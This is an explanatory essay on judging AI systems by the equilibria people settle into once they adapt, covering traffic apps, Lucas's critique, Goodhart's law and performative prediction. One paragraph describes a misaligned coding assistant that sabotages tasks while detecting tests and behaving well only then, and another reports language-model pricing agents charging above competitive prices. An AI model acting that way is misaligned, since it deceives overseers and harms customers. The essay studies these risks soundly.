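# Evaluating AI systems by the human behaviour they lead to

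## How people change once an AI system is in use

Developers usually test an AI system before release, on previously recorded data or with people who have not used it before. Once the system is in use, people start to behave differently. Drivers follow their phones down streets they used to ignore, and students prepare for an exam knowing that a chatbot could sit it for them. Developers then often train the next version on records of this changed behaviour. The conditions of the original test may therefore never occur again, and a good score on it may be a poor guide to what happens after release.

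Evaluating a system by the human behaviour it leads to means asking how well off everyone is once people have adjusted to the system and the system has adjusted to them. Economists and traffic engineers have worked on versions of this question for decades. Machine-learning researchers mostly took it up after 2020.

### A shortcut and an app

The numbers in this example are invented. Each morning 1,000 drivers go from a suburb into the city. The main road takes 30 minutes however many people use it. A shortcut takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it. Yesterday only 50 drivers took the shortcut, and it took them 21 minutes.

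A company now builds a navigation app. Its engineers have perfectly accurate data from yesterday, and they program the app to send each driver down whichever road was faster in that data. A rule that determines what a system does in each situation is the system's *policy*. The engineers test the policy by replaying yesterday's records and find that a main-road driver with the app would have saved nine minutes. This is a *static evaluation*, which scores a system on data or people whose behaviour does not depend on the system. The score is right for a single driver, but if all 1,000 drivers follow the app, the shortcut takes 40 minutes, ten more than the main road.

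Drivers will soon change routes. A person's *best response* is the action that serves that person best, given what everyone else does, the app included. Here, that means leaving the shortcut when it takes more than 30 minutes and joining it when it takes less. Traffic stops shifting when each road has 500 drivers and takes 30 minutes. This is an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own action. Compared with yesterday, 450 drivers have moved to the shortcut. Their move is an *adaptation*, a change in human behaviour, skill or rules caused by the system's presence.

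| Drivers on the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Time on the main road | Average over all 1,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (yesterday) | 21 min | 30 min | 29.55 min |
| 250 | 25 min | 30 min | 28.75 min |
| 500 (equilibrium) | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 1,000 (everyone obeys the app) | 40 min | 30 min | 40 min |

So an app that saved drivers nine minutes in its test saves nobody any time once traffic has settled, and the 50 drivers who already used the shortcut lose nine minutes each. The average trip would be shorter than at this equilibrium, and as short as possible, with 250 drivers on the shortcut. But any of the other 750 could then save almost five minutes by switching, and enough of them would switch to undo the improvement.

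Traffic researchers call this settled state a Wardrop equilibrium. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) describes it as a case of the Nash equilibrium from game theory, and one that need not be best for traffic as a whole. An app can bring it about without reaching every driver. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) simulates the I-210 freeway and the roads beside it. When nobody has an app, the freeway is slow and the side roads are fast, but travel times become equal once about 17% of motorists use one. Real traffic only approximates the equilibrium and never reaches it, according to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022), so equilibrium calculations underestimate congestion. In that paper's simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area's morning peak,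 110 of the 440 kilometres of congested road were local roads newly congested by rerouting.

When its forecast fails, the company retrains the model, as most companies would. *Retraining* means fitting a new version to data gathered while the previous version was in use. Suppose that drivers trust the app completely. The first day's data show 40 minutes on the shortcut, so the second version sends everyone to the main road. The empty shortcut would now take 20 minutes, so the third version sends everyone back. Each version fits the previous day's data but fails once drivers follow its advice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, describes a similar failure in which drivers leaving a concert all receive the same advice and none of them is trying to trick the app.

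A version that sent half the drivers down each road would end the cycle. It would forecast 30 minutes on both roads, the morning's data would match, and retraining would leave it unchanged. People and an AI system have reached an *induced equilibrium* when people have no reason to change how they respond to the system, and retraining on their behaviour no longer changes the system.

### People, organisations and other algorithms

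Roads are a simple case because drivers can change only their route. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI research for treating the world as something that does not react, and sorts the reactions by who is reacting.

Individual people change their habits. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, who teaches advanced mathematical economics at Brown University, let his students take the midterm exam at home for the first time. The average score was 96, while earlier classes had averaged between the 60s and the 80s, and nearly half the students got a perfect 100. When Serrano and his assistants put the exam through ChatGPT, it gave an odd, roundabout solution to one problem, and many students had handed in the same one. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that Serrano sees no plausible explanation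 other than massive cheating. Because the exam had also moved out of the classroom, the jump in scores does not measure the effect of the chatbot alone.

People can also lose skills. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives satellite navigation as an example. Older studies suggest that people who rely on it get worse at finding their own way. A faded skill may take much longer to recover than a habit, which can change back within days, and in the meantime the driver needs the app more than when it was tested.

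Organisations change their rules in response to AI systems. When the navigation app Waze detects heavy traffic on the highways near the George Washington Bridge into New York, it suggests local roads through Leonia, New Jersey. Residents complained that some could no longer get out of their driveways in the morning, according to SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018). The town closed 60 of its public roads to non-local drivers during rush hour. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reports that traffic calmed down, though small businesses complained of losing customers. The rule also changed the app's task, since the fastest route for an outsider could now be illegal. Exam rules are also changing in England, where the university regulator expects institutions to make their assessments "secure". In many cases this will mean testing without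 AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026).

Other algorithms adjust too. Two competing shops may each use software that sets prices by watching the other's. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing algorithms that learned against each other ended up setting prices above the competitive level, although nobody had designed them to collude and they did not communicate.

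These reactions happen at different speeds. A company can update a model within days, but people and institutions take weeks, months or years to develop new skills, routines and laws. A two-week trial of a pricing program might well be long enough to show how a competitor responds but too short to show how a regulator does.

### Lucas's argument about economic policy

Economists met the same difficulty with a government in the place of the app. By the 1970s they had large statistical models of the economy that forecast the next few quarters well, and governments' advisers used the same models to work out what a new policy would do. In simplified form such a model is an equation:

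y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, e is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers economists estimate from past data. To judge a new policy, they put new values of x into the equation, keep θ fixed, and compute the result.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected to keeping the same θ under a new policy. The numbers in θ summarise the decisions of households and firms that were doing the best they could under the old policy. A new policy changes their best decisions, and so changes θ. Lucas therefore wrote it as θ(λ), where λ describes the policy rule in force. The 21 minutes in the app's data also depend on the policy, which in that case was having no app.

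Lucas's best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas set out a small model in which this fails. Suppliers see the price of their own goods rise but cannot tell whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are going up. They attribute part of the rise to higher demand for their goods and produce more. Output therefore goes up only when inflation is higher than suppliers expected. While average inflation stays steady, the data show what looks like a dependable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then permanently raises average inflation, suppliers come to expect the higher rate, and the extra output disappears.

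The errors can be large. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how much a tax credit for new equipment raises investment, assuming that firms expect the credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a frequent, short-lived credit could raise the desired stock of equipment about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then runs for one, the factor was about 4.5, and probably somewhat less with realistic delays in investment. A credit's effect therefore depends on firms' expectations as well as its size, so past data on one kind of credit are not enough to determine the effect of another.

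Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well, but he argued that accuracy over the next few quarters is no evidence that a model can compare policies, because people have often not yet had occasion to change in that time. He also allowed that the parameters θ can drift for other reasons, such as new technology. He thought that economists could hope to estimate how people respond to a policy if the government follows a stable rule that people understand, but that no model could predict the response to unannounced, improvised changes. Economists still disagree about how much his argument matters in practice. Some econometricians attribute most failures of forecasting models to sudden outside shifts, and find little sign in the data of the response he described.

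Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. It is often shortened to the slogan that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which rise before births do, though a government that restricted ring sales could not count on fewer babies. Lucas's argument gives a reason why such regularities fail, which is that people revise their decisions when policy changes. Forecasters can respond by modelling that revision.

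### What current tests hold fixed

Most tests of AI systems hold θ fixed. A typical benchmark has a scoring rule and a set of questions that stay the same however good the system becomes or however widely people use it. This practice comes from how developers build the models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, assumes a fixed distribution of data that the model's predictions cannot change.

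Fixed tests are useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and they let developers compare two systems on equal terms. They miss little when nothing responds to what the system does, as in checking a mathematical proof. Trivedi and colleagues expect the usual methods to keep working in narrow domains, and direct their criticism at the testing of systems that act among people, organisations and other software.

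Tests that involve users tend to assume that the user doesn't change. Mitchell and colleagues observe that chatbot evaluations generally cover one stretch of conversation and treat the user's goal and profile as fixed. Over months of use, both change. Ten mentions of low mood in one session may be curiosity, they argue, while one mention a week for ten weeks may be a warning sign, and a single-session test cannot distinguish the two. Even benchmarks meant to measure effects on people often score isolated replies, according to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), so they miss a chatbot that gradually encourages dependence.

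Most studies of people working alongside AI look at how only one side adapts. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of that research, counts eight works in which the system adapts to the person, twelve in which the person adapts to the system, and seven in which both do. It finds almost no work that measures whether the pair improves over time. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluators mistake performance at release for lasting usefulness, and calls for repeated measurement that would detect fading skills.

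Tests also leave out the passage of time. A score usually has no expiry date, although users adapt and developers retrain at different rates for different systems. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats test evidence as decaying over time, and proposes recertifying a system when the evidence for it has grown too weak. Tests mostly omit the wider surroundings too. For example, a question-answering benchmark doesn't include an exam board that might ban the tool or a competitor that might retrain its own model in response.

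## The case for judging a system by the state it leads to

A test that leaves out exam boards and competitors can still be good enough if their reactions are small or soon over. The case for judging a system by the state people settle into rests on three premises:

1. People change what they do once a system is in use.
2. The change affects how well the system works, how well people fare, or both.
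3. The changed behaviour lasts much longer than the first weeks.

If all three premises are true of a system, most of the good and harm it does comes after people have adapted to it, so a test should score that period. Each premise is true of only some systems.

### How far the premises hold

There is plenty of evidence that people adapt. Trivedi and colleagues collect cases from more than a dozen kinds of system. Writers who see automatic phrase suggestions tend to use the suggested phrases, and their prose becomes less varied. Car insurers that set premiums by monitored speed and braking give drivers a reason to drive differently. Automated devices on an electricity grid that all follow the same price signal can shift demand to another hour instead of reducing it. Trivedi and colleagues chose these cases because somebody or something adapted, so we can't use them to estimate how common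 large reactions are.

People's adaptation to the system also has to affect the outcome. A weather forecast changes who carries an umbrella but has no effect on the rain, so a forecaster can safely test on old records. When adaptation does affect the outcome, the system's score and people's welfare can move in opposite directions. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who train with AI annotations and gradually lose the ability to catch what the AI misses. The radiologists confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Agreement between the two could then rise every year while diagnosis got worse. Adaptation can also help, as when users learn where a chatbot tends to go wrong, check those answers, and get more out of it than the people in the original test did.

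The premise about duration is the weakest. In a short talk, *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Leibo (2024) guesses that society can look very different within months or a few years, because each person who changes gives others more reason to change. If people use a system for three years and take the first three months to adapt to it, eleven-twelfths of its use falls in the adapted state. Developers replace models faster than that, but people mostly adapt to what successive versions have in common. Students, for example, respond to the existence of a chatbot that can pass the exam, and hardly care which version it is. But if people's best response changes with each version, no adapted state lasts long enough to deserve most of the weight. There is little data on this. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the link between short behavioural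 experiments and long-run dynamics among the field's open questions.

### Tests that respond to the system

Trivedi and colleagues write an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is the distribution of interactions in which the system is tested and μ turns its behaviour in them into a score. In a static evaluation, D is the same for every policy π being tested. A *dynamic evaluation* tests a system in interactions with people or agents who adapt to it, so D becomes D_π, a distribution that depends on the policy. Adding tasks or more varied users to D does not make an evaluation dynamic unless some of those users would act differently under another policy.

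The same paper defines the gap between historical and deployed performance:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the reward the policy earns if everyone behaves as in the historical data, and J_deploy is the reward it earns once others have responded. For a main-road driver using the navigation app, the gap between the two is the nine-minute saving that appears in the replay but not at equilibrium. The gap measures only what the developer chose to reward. For example, a pricing program that makes its profit by charging customers more has no gap if that profit matches what its tests predicted.

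Trivedi and colleagues call a policy *self-undermining* if the changes that most improve its score on historical data make it perform worse in use. Their argument uses the chain rule from calculus. A small change in the direction that training favours would improve the policy's performance in use if everyone else behaved as before. But everyone else responds, which lowers performance by the size of their response multiplied by the harm each unit of response does. If that loss is larger than the direct improvement, performance in use falls while the training score keeps rising.

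The shortcut and its 1,000 drivers show how this can happen. Suppose the engineers can choose how many drivers the app moves to the shortcut. Replaying the old data credits the app with saving nine minutes for every driver it moves. With 400 drivers on the shortcut, the trip takes 28 minutes, so the next driver moved there saves two minutes but slows each of the other 400 by 1.2 seconds, or eight minutes in total. The drivers as a group lose six minutes, while the replay records a gain of nine. Until 250 drivers are on the shortcut, moving one more improves both the replay result and the real total. Beyond that, each additional driver still improves the replay result but makes the real total worse.

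The proof assumes that others best-respond to the policy, that their responses change smoothly as the policy changes, that the patterns it exploits hold only while others keep their behaviour fixed, and that the responses hurt whoever deployed the system. The last assumption most needs evidence. Where users adapt in helpful ways, a system can perform better in use than in testing. Trivedi and colleagues also expect more capable systems to provoke stronger adaptation. That seems right for a trading program whose rivals lose what it gains, but much less obvious for a translation program. The proof does not settle whether they do, because it assumes a strong response.

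A dynamic evaluation is hard to build well. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the simulated or real people in it must adapt strategically, in ways that resemble real use. The tester has to cut off the regress in which users anticipate a system that anticipates them, and specify which kind of equilibrium the score refers to. Scores must also be comparable across systems and groups of users. Trivedi and colleagues find no existing method that does all of this.

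Games between models are a partial attempt to judge systems by the state they lead to. In the experiments of *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), a model's competence depended on its opponent and on how both adapted. The paper also warns that such tests can stop separating good models from better ones. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same expected payoff, so models that play close to equilibrium all score alike. This is a problem for ranking models, but it matters less for judging a deployment, where the aim is to find the payoff at equilibrium.

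### Better and worse equilibria

Leibo's talk illustrates the risk to society with a game that has three equilibria. The two players start in one where each gets two points. In the other two equilibria, each gets one point or each gets three. In one such game, two people choose among three conventions and score zero unless they choose the same one. This report added the zero scores.

| | Second player uses A | Second player uses B | Second player uses C |
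|---|---|---|---|
| First player uses A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First player uses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player uses C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two people who both use A will keep using it, although C would be better for both, because whoever switches alone gets nothing. A new technology might get them to switch at the same time. Leibo calls the possibility of ending up at (1, 1) an equilibrium risk and the possibility of reaching (3, 3) an equilibrium opportunity, and thinks evaluators should consider both.

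Trivedi and colleagues turn this into a formula. Each equilibrium has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which people's adjustments lead to it. A deployment can push people from one basin into another. Its *equilibrium selection risk* is welfare in the old equilibrium minus welfare in the new one, where welfare might be the sum of everyone's payoffs or the lowest individual payoff. If welfare is the sum, moving from payoffs of (2, 2) to (1, 1) gives a risk of 4 − 2 = 2, and moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) gives 4 − 6 = −2, which is a gain. The formula doesn't settle what welfare should include.

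Small details of a release, such as its timing, scale or interface, may decide which stable state people end up in. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of conventions in populations of AI agents, finds that a population can move through an intermediate convention to one it would never have adopted directly. A small minority can sometimes trigger this by temporarily promoting the intermediate convention. This route can lead to a safer convention or a worse one. Because all the conventions in the study were equally good, it shows how groups move between conventions but not how much they would lose by moving to a worse one.

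Leibo also gives the example of a fishery that can last indefinitely while everyone fishes with nets but becomes unsustainable once people can use dynamite. He argues more generally that norms often depend on some action being difficult, and that nobody may notice this until the action becomes easier. Misinformation that is easy to produce could disrupt arrangements that relied on its being laborious to write, and AI assistants that make dozens of restaurant bookings could disrupt the custom of taking reservations by phone.

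The game has the same three equilibria before and after the technology arrives, but in the fishery, fishing with nets may no longer be an equilibrium once dynamite is available, because each fisher catches more today by switching. This difference affects whether a release can be undone. Players stuck at (1, 1) stay there even if the technology that moved them disappears, whereas a ban on dynamite could bring the nets back if there are still fish. The formula of Trivedi and colleagues compares equilibria within a fixed set, so it fits the game better than the fishery.

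### Ordinary drift, and systems that recognise a test

Developers have long known that data change after release. A flu season changes which patients come to a hospital, and a new camera changes the images a classifier receives. This is ordinary *distribution shift*, which would have happened without the model. In adaptation, the data would have changed differently if a different policy had been in use. Retraining on recent data is a reasonable remedy for ordinary shift, but after adaptation the retrained model will change the data again, as when the navigation app kept sending everyone back and forth. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat adaptation as a shift caused by deployment itself. They suggest that even an attacker altering an input to fool a classifier is an example.

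A test can also mislead because the AI system behaves differently while it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not want. If a misaligned assistant would sabotage 1% of its tasks at random, then after 1,000 tests without sabotage, the odds that it is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. But those results offer no reassurance if the assistant can recognise a test and behave well only then.

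Here the system changes between test and use, whereas in the app example the people change. An evaluator worried about the system changing needs tests that it cannot distinguish from real use, but to see how people adapt, the evaluator has to give them time and reason to change. A system could pass perfectly disguised tests, behave the same way in real use, and still lead people into a worse equilibrium.

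### If people never settle, or could settle in several ways

One objection is that society may never reach an equilibrium, and theory gives this real support. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) notes that seven decades of research have produced no learning rule that leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game and is feasible for players to compute. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning process converges to the Nash equilibria. Biggar and colleagues point out that this proof depends on a game with unusual numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence.

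Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, studied how often learning fails in less special games, using two-player games with random payoffs. In these games, the players' best replies often form a cycle, in which each keeps reacting to the other until they return to where they started. When each player had ten moves and their interests were strongly opposed (a payoff correlation of −0.7), only 2.7% of games were free of such cycles. The share of cycles in a game also predicted fairly well how often six more realistic learning rules failed to settle. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that real games may be unlike random ones. Simple learning does reach equilibrium in some classes of game, including potential games, of which the shortcut example is one.

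An evaluator can still score behaviour that never settles. Biggar and colleagues describe a theorem that any process of this kind ends up in a region it keeps returning to, allowing for tiny errors. If the app sends everyone down the shortcut one day and the main road the next, trips alternate between 40 and 30 minutes. The average of 35 minutes is worse than the 29.55 minutes before the app. An evaluator can compare this long-run pattern with others even though it is not an equilibrium. Trivedi and colleagues care about how people select equilibria and then select again as conditions change, so they also do not need society to reach a final state.

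Another difficulty is that there may be several equilibria. Biggar and colleagues write that nobody has a principled and computationally feasible way of dealing with this. Averaging the outcomes is a poor substitute because it can hide a bad one. In Leibo's game, a release with an even chance of leading to (1, 1) or (3, 3) has an expected payoff of (2, 2), which is what people had before, so a single averaged score would make it look harmless. It seems better to report each plausible state with a rough probability, and to say which features of the release might make one state more likely than another.

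Harm done on the way to the settled state also counts. Students who start university after chatbots arrive and finish before exams change will spend their whole degree in the transition. Trivedi and colleagues note that in some models the time needed to reach the most robust equilibrium grows exponentially with population size, in which case everyone alive is in the transition. The settled state should therefore get weight in proportion to the time people spend in it, and the path to it needs its own score.

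### Whether anyone can predict the outcome

All of this assumes that an evaluator can say something useful about the adapted state in advance. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that evaluators can predict much about it, and they give three reasons.

One is that a large release of a capable system creates situations that have never existed, so no historical data describe them. But the same paper calls adaptations "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". Anyone could have foreseen that some students would use a chatbot that can answer their exam questions, though perhaps not how many. Knowing the kind of adaptation is enough for some decisions, such as moving the exam back into the classroom, but not for comparing two tutoring systems that both tempt students to cheat.

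The second reason is that people react to forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts come true even after people react to them. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents their results as background to the machine-learning research. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can find such forecasts efficiently, however irregular people's reactions are. This result assumes that the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not people's characteristics.

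A small example from Perdomo shows why this is only a partial answer. Suppose the true chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point lower when the forecast is above 50%. No single forecast can then be right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% will be right on average, but the event is then close to a coin toss, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and cut the error to 0.01. So a forecast can match the outcomes it produces and still lead to a poor state. Perdomo's method also relies on reactions to forecasts already published, which an evaluator does not have before release.

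Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of modelling have not produced reliable long-range price forecasts because traders act on any pattern they find. But "easy profits will mostly disappear" is still a fairly good prediction about the state the market reaches once traders have adapted, and evaluators usually need predictions of that kind.

The third reason is complexity. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, gives evidence that reaching an equilibrium takes prohibitively long in some games. Economists used to have an easier alternative, the *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. A navigation app would be such a mediator if every driver had reason to follow it. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, by Anagnostides,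 Golowich and colleagues (2026), proves that even an approximate correlated equilibrium can be as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium when players have very large sets of strategies.

These results are about the worst case, and correlated equilibria remain easy to compute when each player has a manageable list of options. If a computer can't find an equilibrium in reasonable time, a crowd of drivers or students probably won't either, so an evaluator has little use for the exact equilibrium. The evaluator should instead ask where people end up when they follow the simple rules they really use, as in agent-based modelling. The answer will be approximate, and good only if the rules are realistic.

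### Leaving it to competition, or waiting for a disaster

Competition may not remove the need to predict a system's effects, even if users can abandon systems that make life worse and competitors can offer better ones. Trivedi and colleagues argue that selection favours cooperation only when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other, and have ways to build reputations and punish cheats. Markets also need clear rights and limited side effects on outsiders. AI systems often act anonymously or through intermediaries, and developers can retrain them or release them under another name.

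The evidence supports a weaker version of this reply. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models ended up charging more than the competitive price, as simpler algorithms had before them. Customers would have borne the extra cost, and competition between the sellers did not correct it. In other experiments, language-model agents playing a repeated game with identifiable partners cooperated under pressure from rival groups. A hospital that buys software from the same supplier for ten years is closer to the repeated game than to the pricing experiments. Competition may well serve the hospital, and an evaluator could check whether it does.

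Individual choices can also keep a group in a state that is worse for everyone. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes people who hide their use of AI because they cannot tell whether colleagues would disapprove. Each person does what is best for themselves, and cooperating would bring any one of them only a tiny benefit in the short term. According to the paper, a norm set by some authority can move the group out of that state.

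No disaster has yet shown that this kind of evaluation is necessary. Trivedi and colleagues respond with cases of lesser harm, including studies that link recommendation algorithms to polarisation and the Flash Crash, in which automated trading contributed to extreme market instability. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that by the time a technology's effects are undeniable, changing it has become expensive. The cases show that systems can do harm together while each does its own job, but not that a dynamic evaluation would have given warning in time. An argument from the absence of disaster so far could also justify almost any precaution. A sensible response is to spend more on evaluation where a release is large and hard to reverse, and less on a tool that users can quickly stop using.

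### Prediction and participation

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even perfect forecasts could not replace the participation of those affected. In an open society, people must be able to challenge important decisions, contribute what only they know and demand reasons. People also disagree about values, and any single objective settles that disagreement for them. Predicting their behaviour at scale would also require watching them across parts of life they expect to keep separate. The paper treats these as limits on what a developer may do, however good the results.

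This would undercut the evaluation of settled states if a developer used the evaluation to compute the best equilibrium and steer everyone there. But the same authors recommend dynamic evaluation, and they object to a system or developer acting on its own predictions without asking anyone. A forecast of where a release will lead can just as well inform the people who have to live with it.

The claim does limit what a score can do. If a system changes what people want, they may report being content with a state they would have refused beforehand, and a forecast cannot settle which judgement should count. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) goes further and argues for continuous institutional engagement instead of a search for equilibria. That is good advice when conditions change too fast for any state to last. Even then, the people involved have to make decisions,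 and they would want to know what is likely to happen if they do nothing.

Participation can also change the outcome, as it did when Leonia closed its roads to through traffic sent by Waze. A traffic model that assumed fixed road rules would have predicted the wrong state. A better model might have predicted the closures, but the town would still have had to decide to make them.

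## What repeated retraining converges to

Drivers and town councils adjust to a navigation app while its developer keeps retraining it on their latest behaviour. Whether this process settles, and whether it settles on a good outcome, depends on how people respond. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt formulated the question mathematically in *Performative Prediction*, which shares its title with the later survey. *Performativity* is a deployed model's influence on the data that developers later use to test or train it.

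A developer normally looks for the model with the lowest average *loss*, a number that measures how far predictions are from what happened. The 2020 paper replaces the usual fixed distribution of data with a *distribution map*, written D(θ). The symbol θ now stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. A model's average loss on its own D(θ) is its *performative risk*. Retraining repeats a single step, which the paper calls repeated risk minimisation:

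θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t))

A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already fits the data it brings about. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss on the data it brings about, and it need not be a stable point. To test for stability, the developer holds the data fixed and checks whether another model would fit them better. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this takes only one release and one refit, whereas certifying an optimum requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that model would bring about.

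Using the map D(θ) means assuming that people respond to a given model in the same way regardless of when it is released or what came before it. D(θ) is therefore best read as people's behaviour after they have finished adapting to θ. On that reading, a stable point is an induced equilibrium.

### A coin that leans towards its forecast

The paper's simplest example is a biased coin. Each person has a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and the model forecasts that the probability of a "yes" outcome is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + mX + eθX, where m is how far the outcome leans without any model and e is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome.

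With m = 0.1 and e = 0.25, 60% of people with X = +1 have a "yes" outcome before there is a model (the others are their mirror image), so the first version forecasts 60%. Once it is in use, its forecast raises the true figure to 62.5%. The second version forecasts 62.5%, which raises the true figure again, but by less. Retraining converges to θ = m/(1 − e) = 0.133, where the model forecasts 63.3% and 63.3% of these people have a "yes" outcome.

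The performative optimum is θ = m/(1 − 2e) = 0.2. This model forecasts 70% when the true figure is 65%, but it still has a lower loss than the stable point, whose forecast is exactly right. The loss is the average squared error, which is the sum of how unpredictable the outcome is and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability.

| Model | Forecast | True probability | Unpredictability | Squared gap | Loss |
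|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version (θ = 0.1) | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
| Stable point (θ = 0.133) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| Performative optimum (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The exaggerated forecast pushes people further towards the predicted outcome, and more certain outcomes are easier to predict. So the optimum does better partly by making people more predictable. This may not benefit them. For example, if "yes" means defaulting on a loan, the optimum produces more defaults in this group than the stable point does. Retraining would also undo the optimum. The data would show 65%, the next version would forecast 65%, and later versions would gradually return to 63.3%.

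The two losses are close because the forecast has only a modest effect. *Performative Prediction* proves that when the loss curves upward strongly enough around its minimum, the distance between any stable point and any optimum has an upper bound proportional to the model's influence. A developer whose model has little effect on people's behaviour can therefore retrain and ignore the difference.

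When forecasts have more influence on outcomes, the stable point can be the worst model available. An example is the coin example with m = 0 and e = 0.75, where θ is kept between 0 and 0.5 so that the probabilities are valid. Each round of retraining cuts θ by a quarter, so the model approaches a forecast of 50% for everyone. That forecast is correct, but its loss of 0.25 is higher than that of any other permitted θ. With θ = 0.5, the model would forecast 100% for people with X = +1 when the true figure was 87.5%, yet its loss would be half as large. Perdomo's forecaster who switches at random between two forecasts had the same problem, which can arise even when forecasts match the outcomes in every subgroup and at every forecast level.

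### Why weak influence lets retraining settle

In the coin example, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by e. The main theorem of the 2020 paper extends this to a broad class of models, using three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* e is how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The paper measures the movement of data by the earth mover's distance, which is how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
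- The *smoothness* β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data change.
- The *curvature* γ is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters leave their best values.

If two models are one unit apart, the data they lead to are at most e apart. When the data move by some distance, the best-fitting parameters move by at most β/γ times as much, because the minimum of a sharply curved loss moves less than that of a flat one. One round of retraining therefore turns a distance of 1 into a distance of at most ρ = eβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, retraining is a *contraction*, meaning that any two starting models get closer with every round, so all of them approach the only stable point. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

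All of the assumptions are necessary. Suppose that the loss is y times θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and that the outcome y equals eθ. Because this loss has no curvature, the best θ is always at one end of the range. Unless θ starts at exactly 0, retraining makes it jump between −1 and 1 forever, even if e is tiny.

The theorem also fails when people act on a threshold. Suppose a model forecasts the chance of a jam on a road. If the forecast is 50% or more, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it is lower, they come and the road jams. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 100% and 0%, as the navigation app alternated between roads. Each forecast is completely wrong, and no stable point exists. The developer's best option is to forecast 50% each time, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

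Thresholds like this are common where officials act on scores. Public schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff and greatly change that chance, so no finite value of e describes the response.

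### Strong influence and mixtures of models

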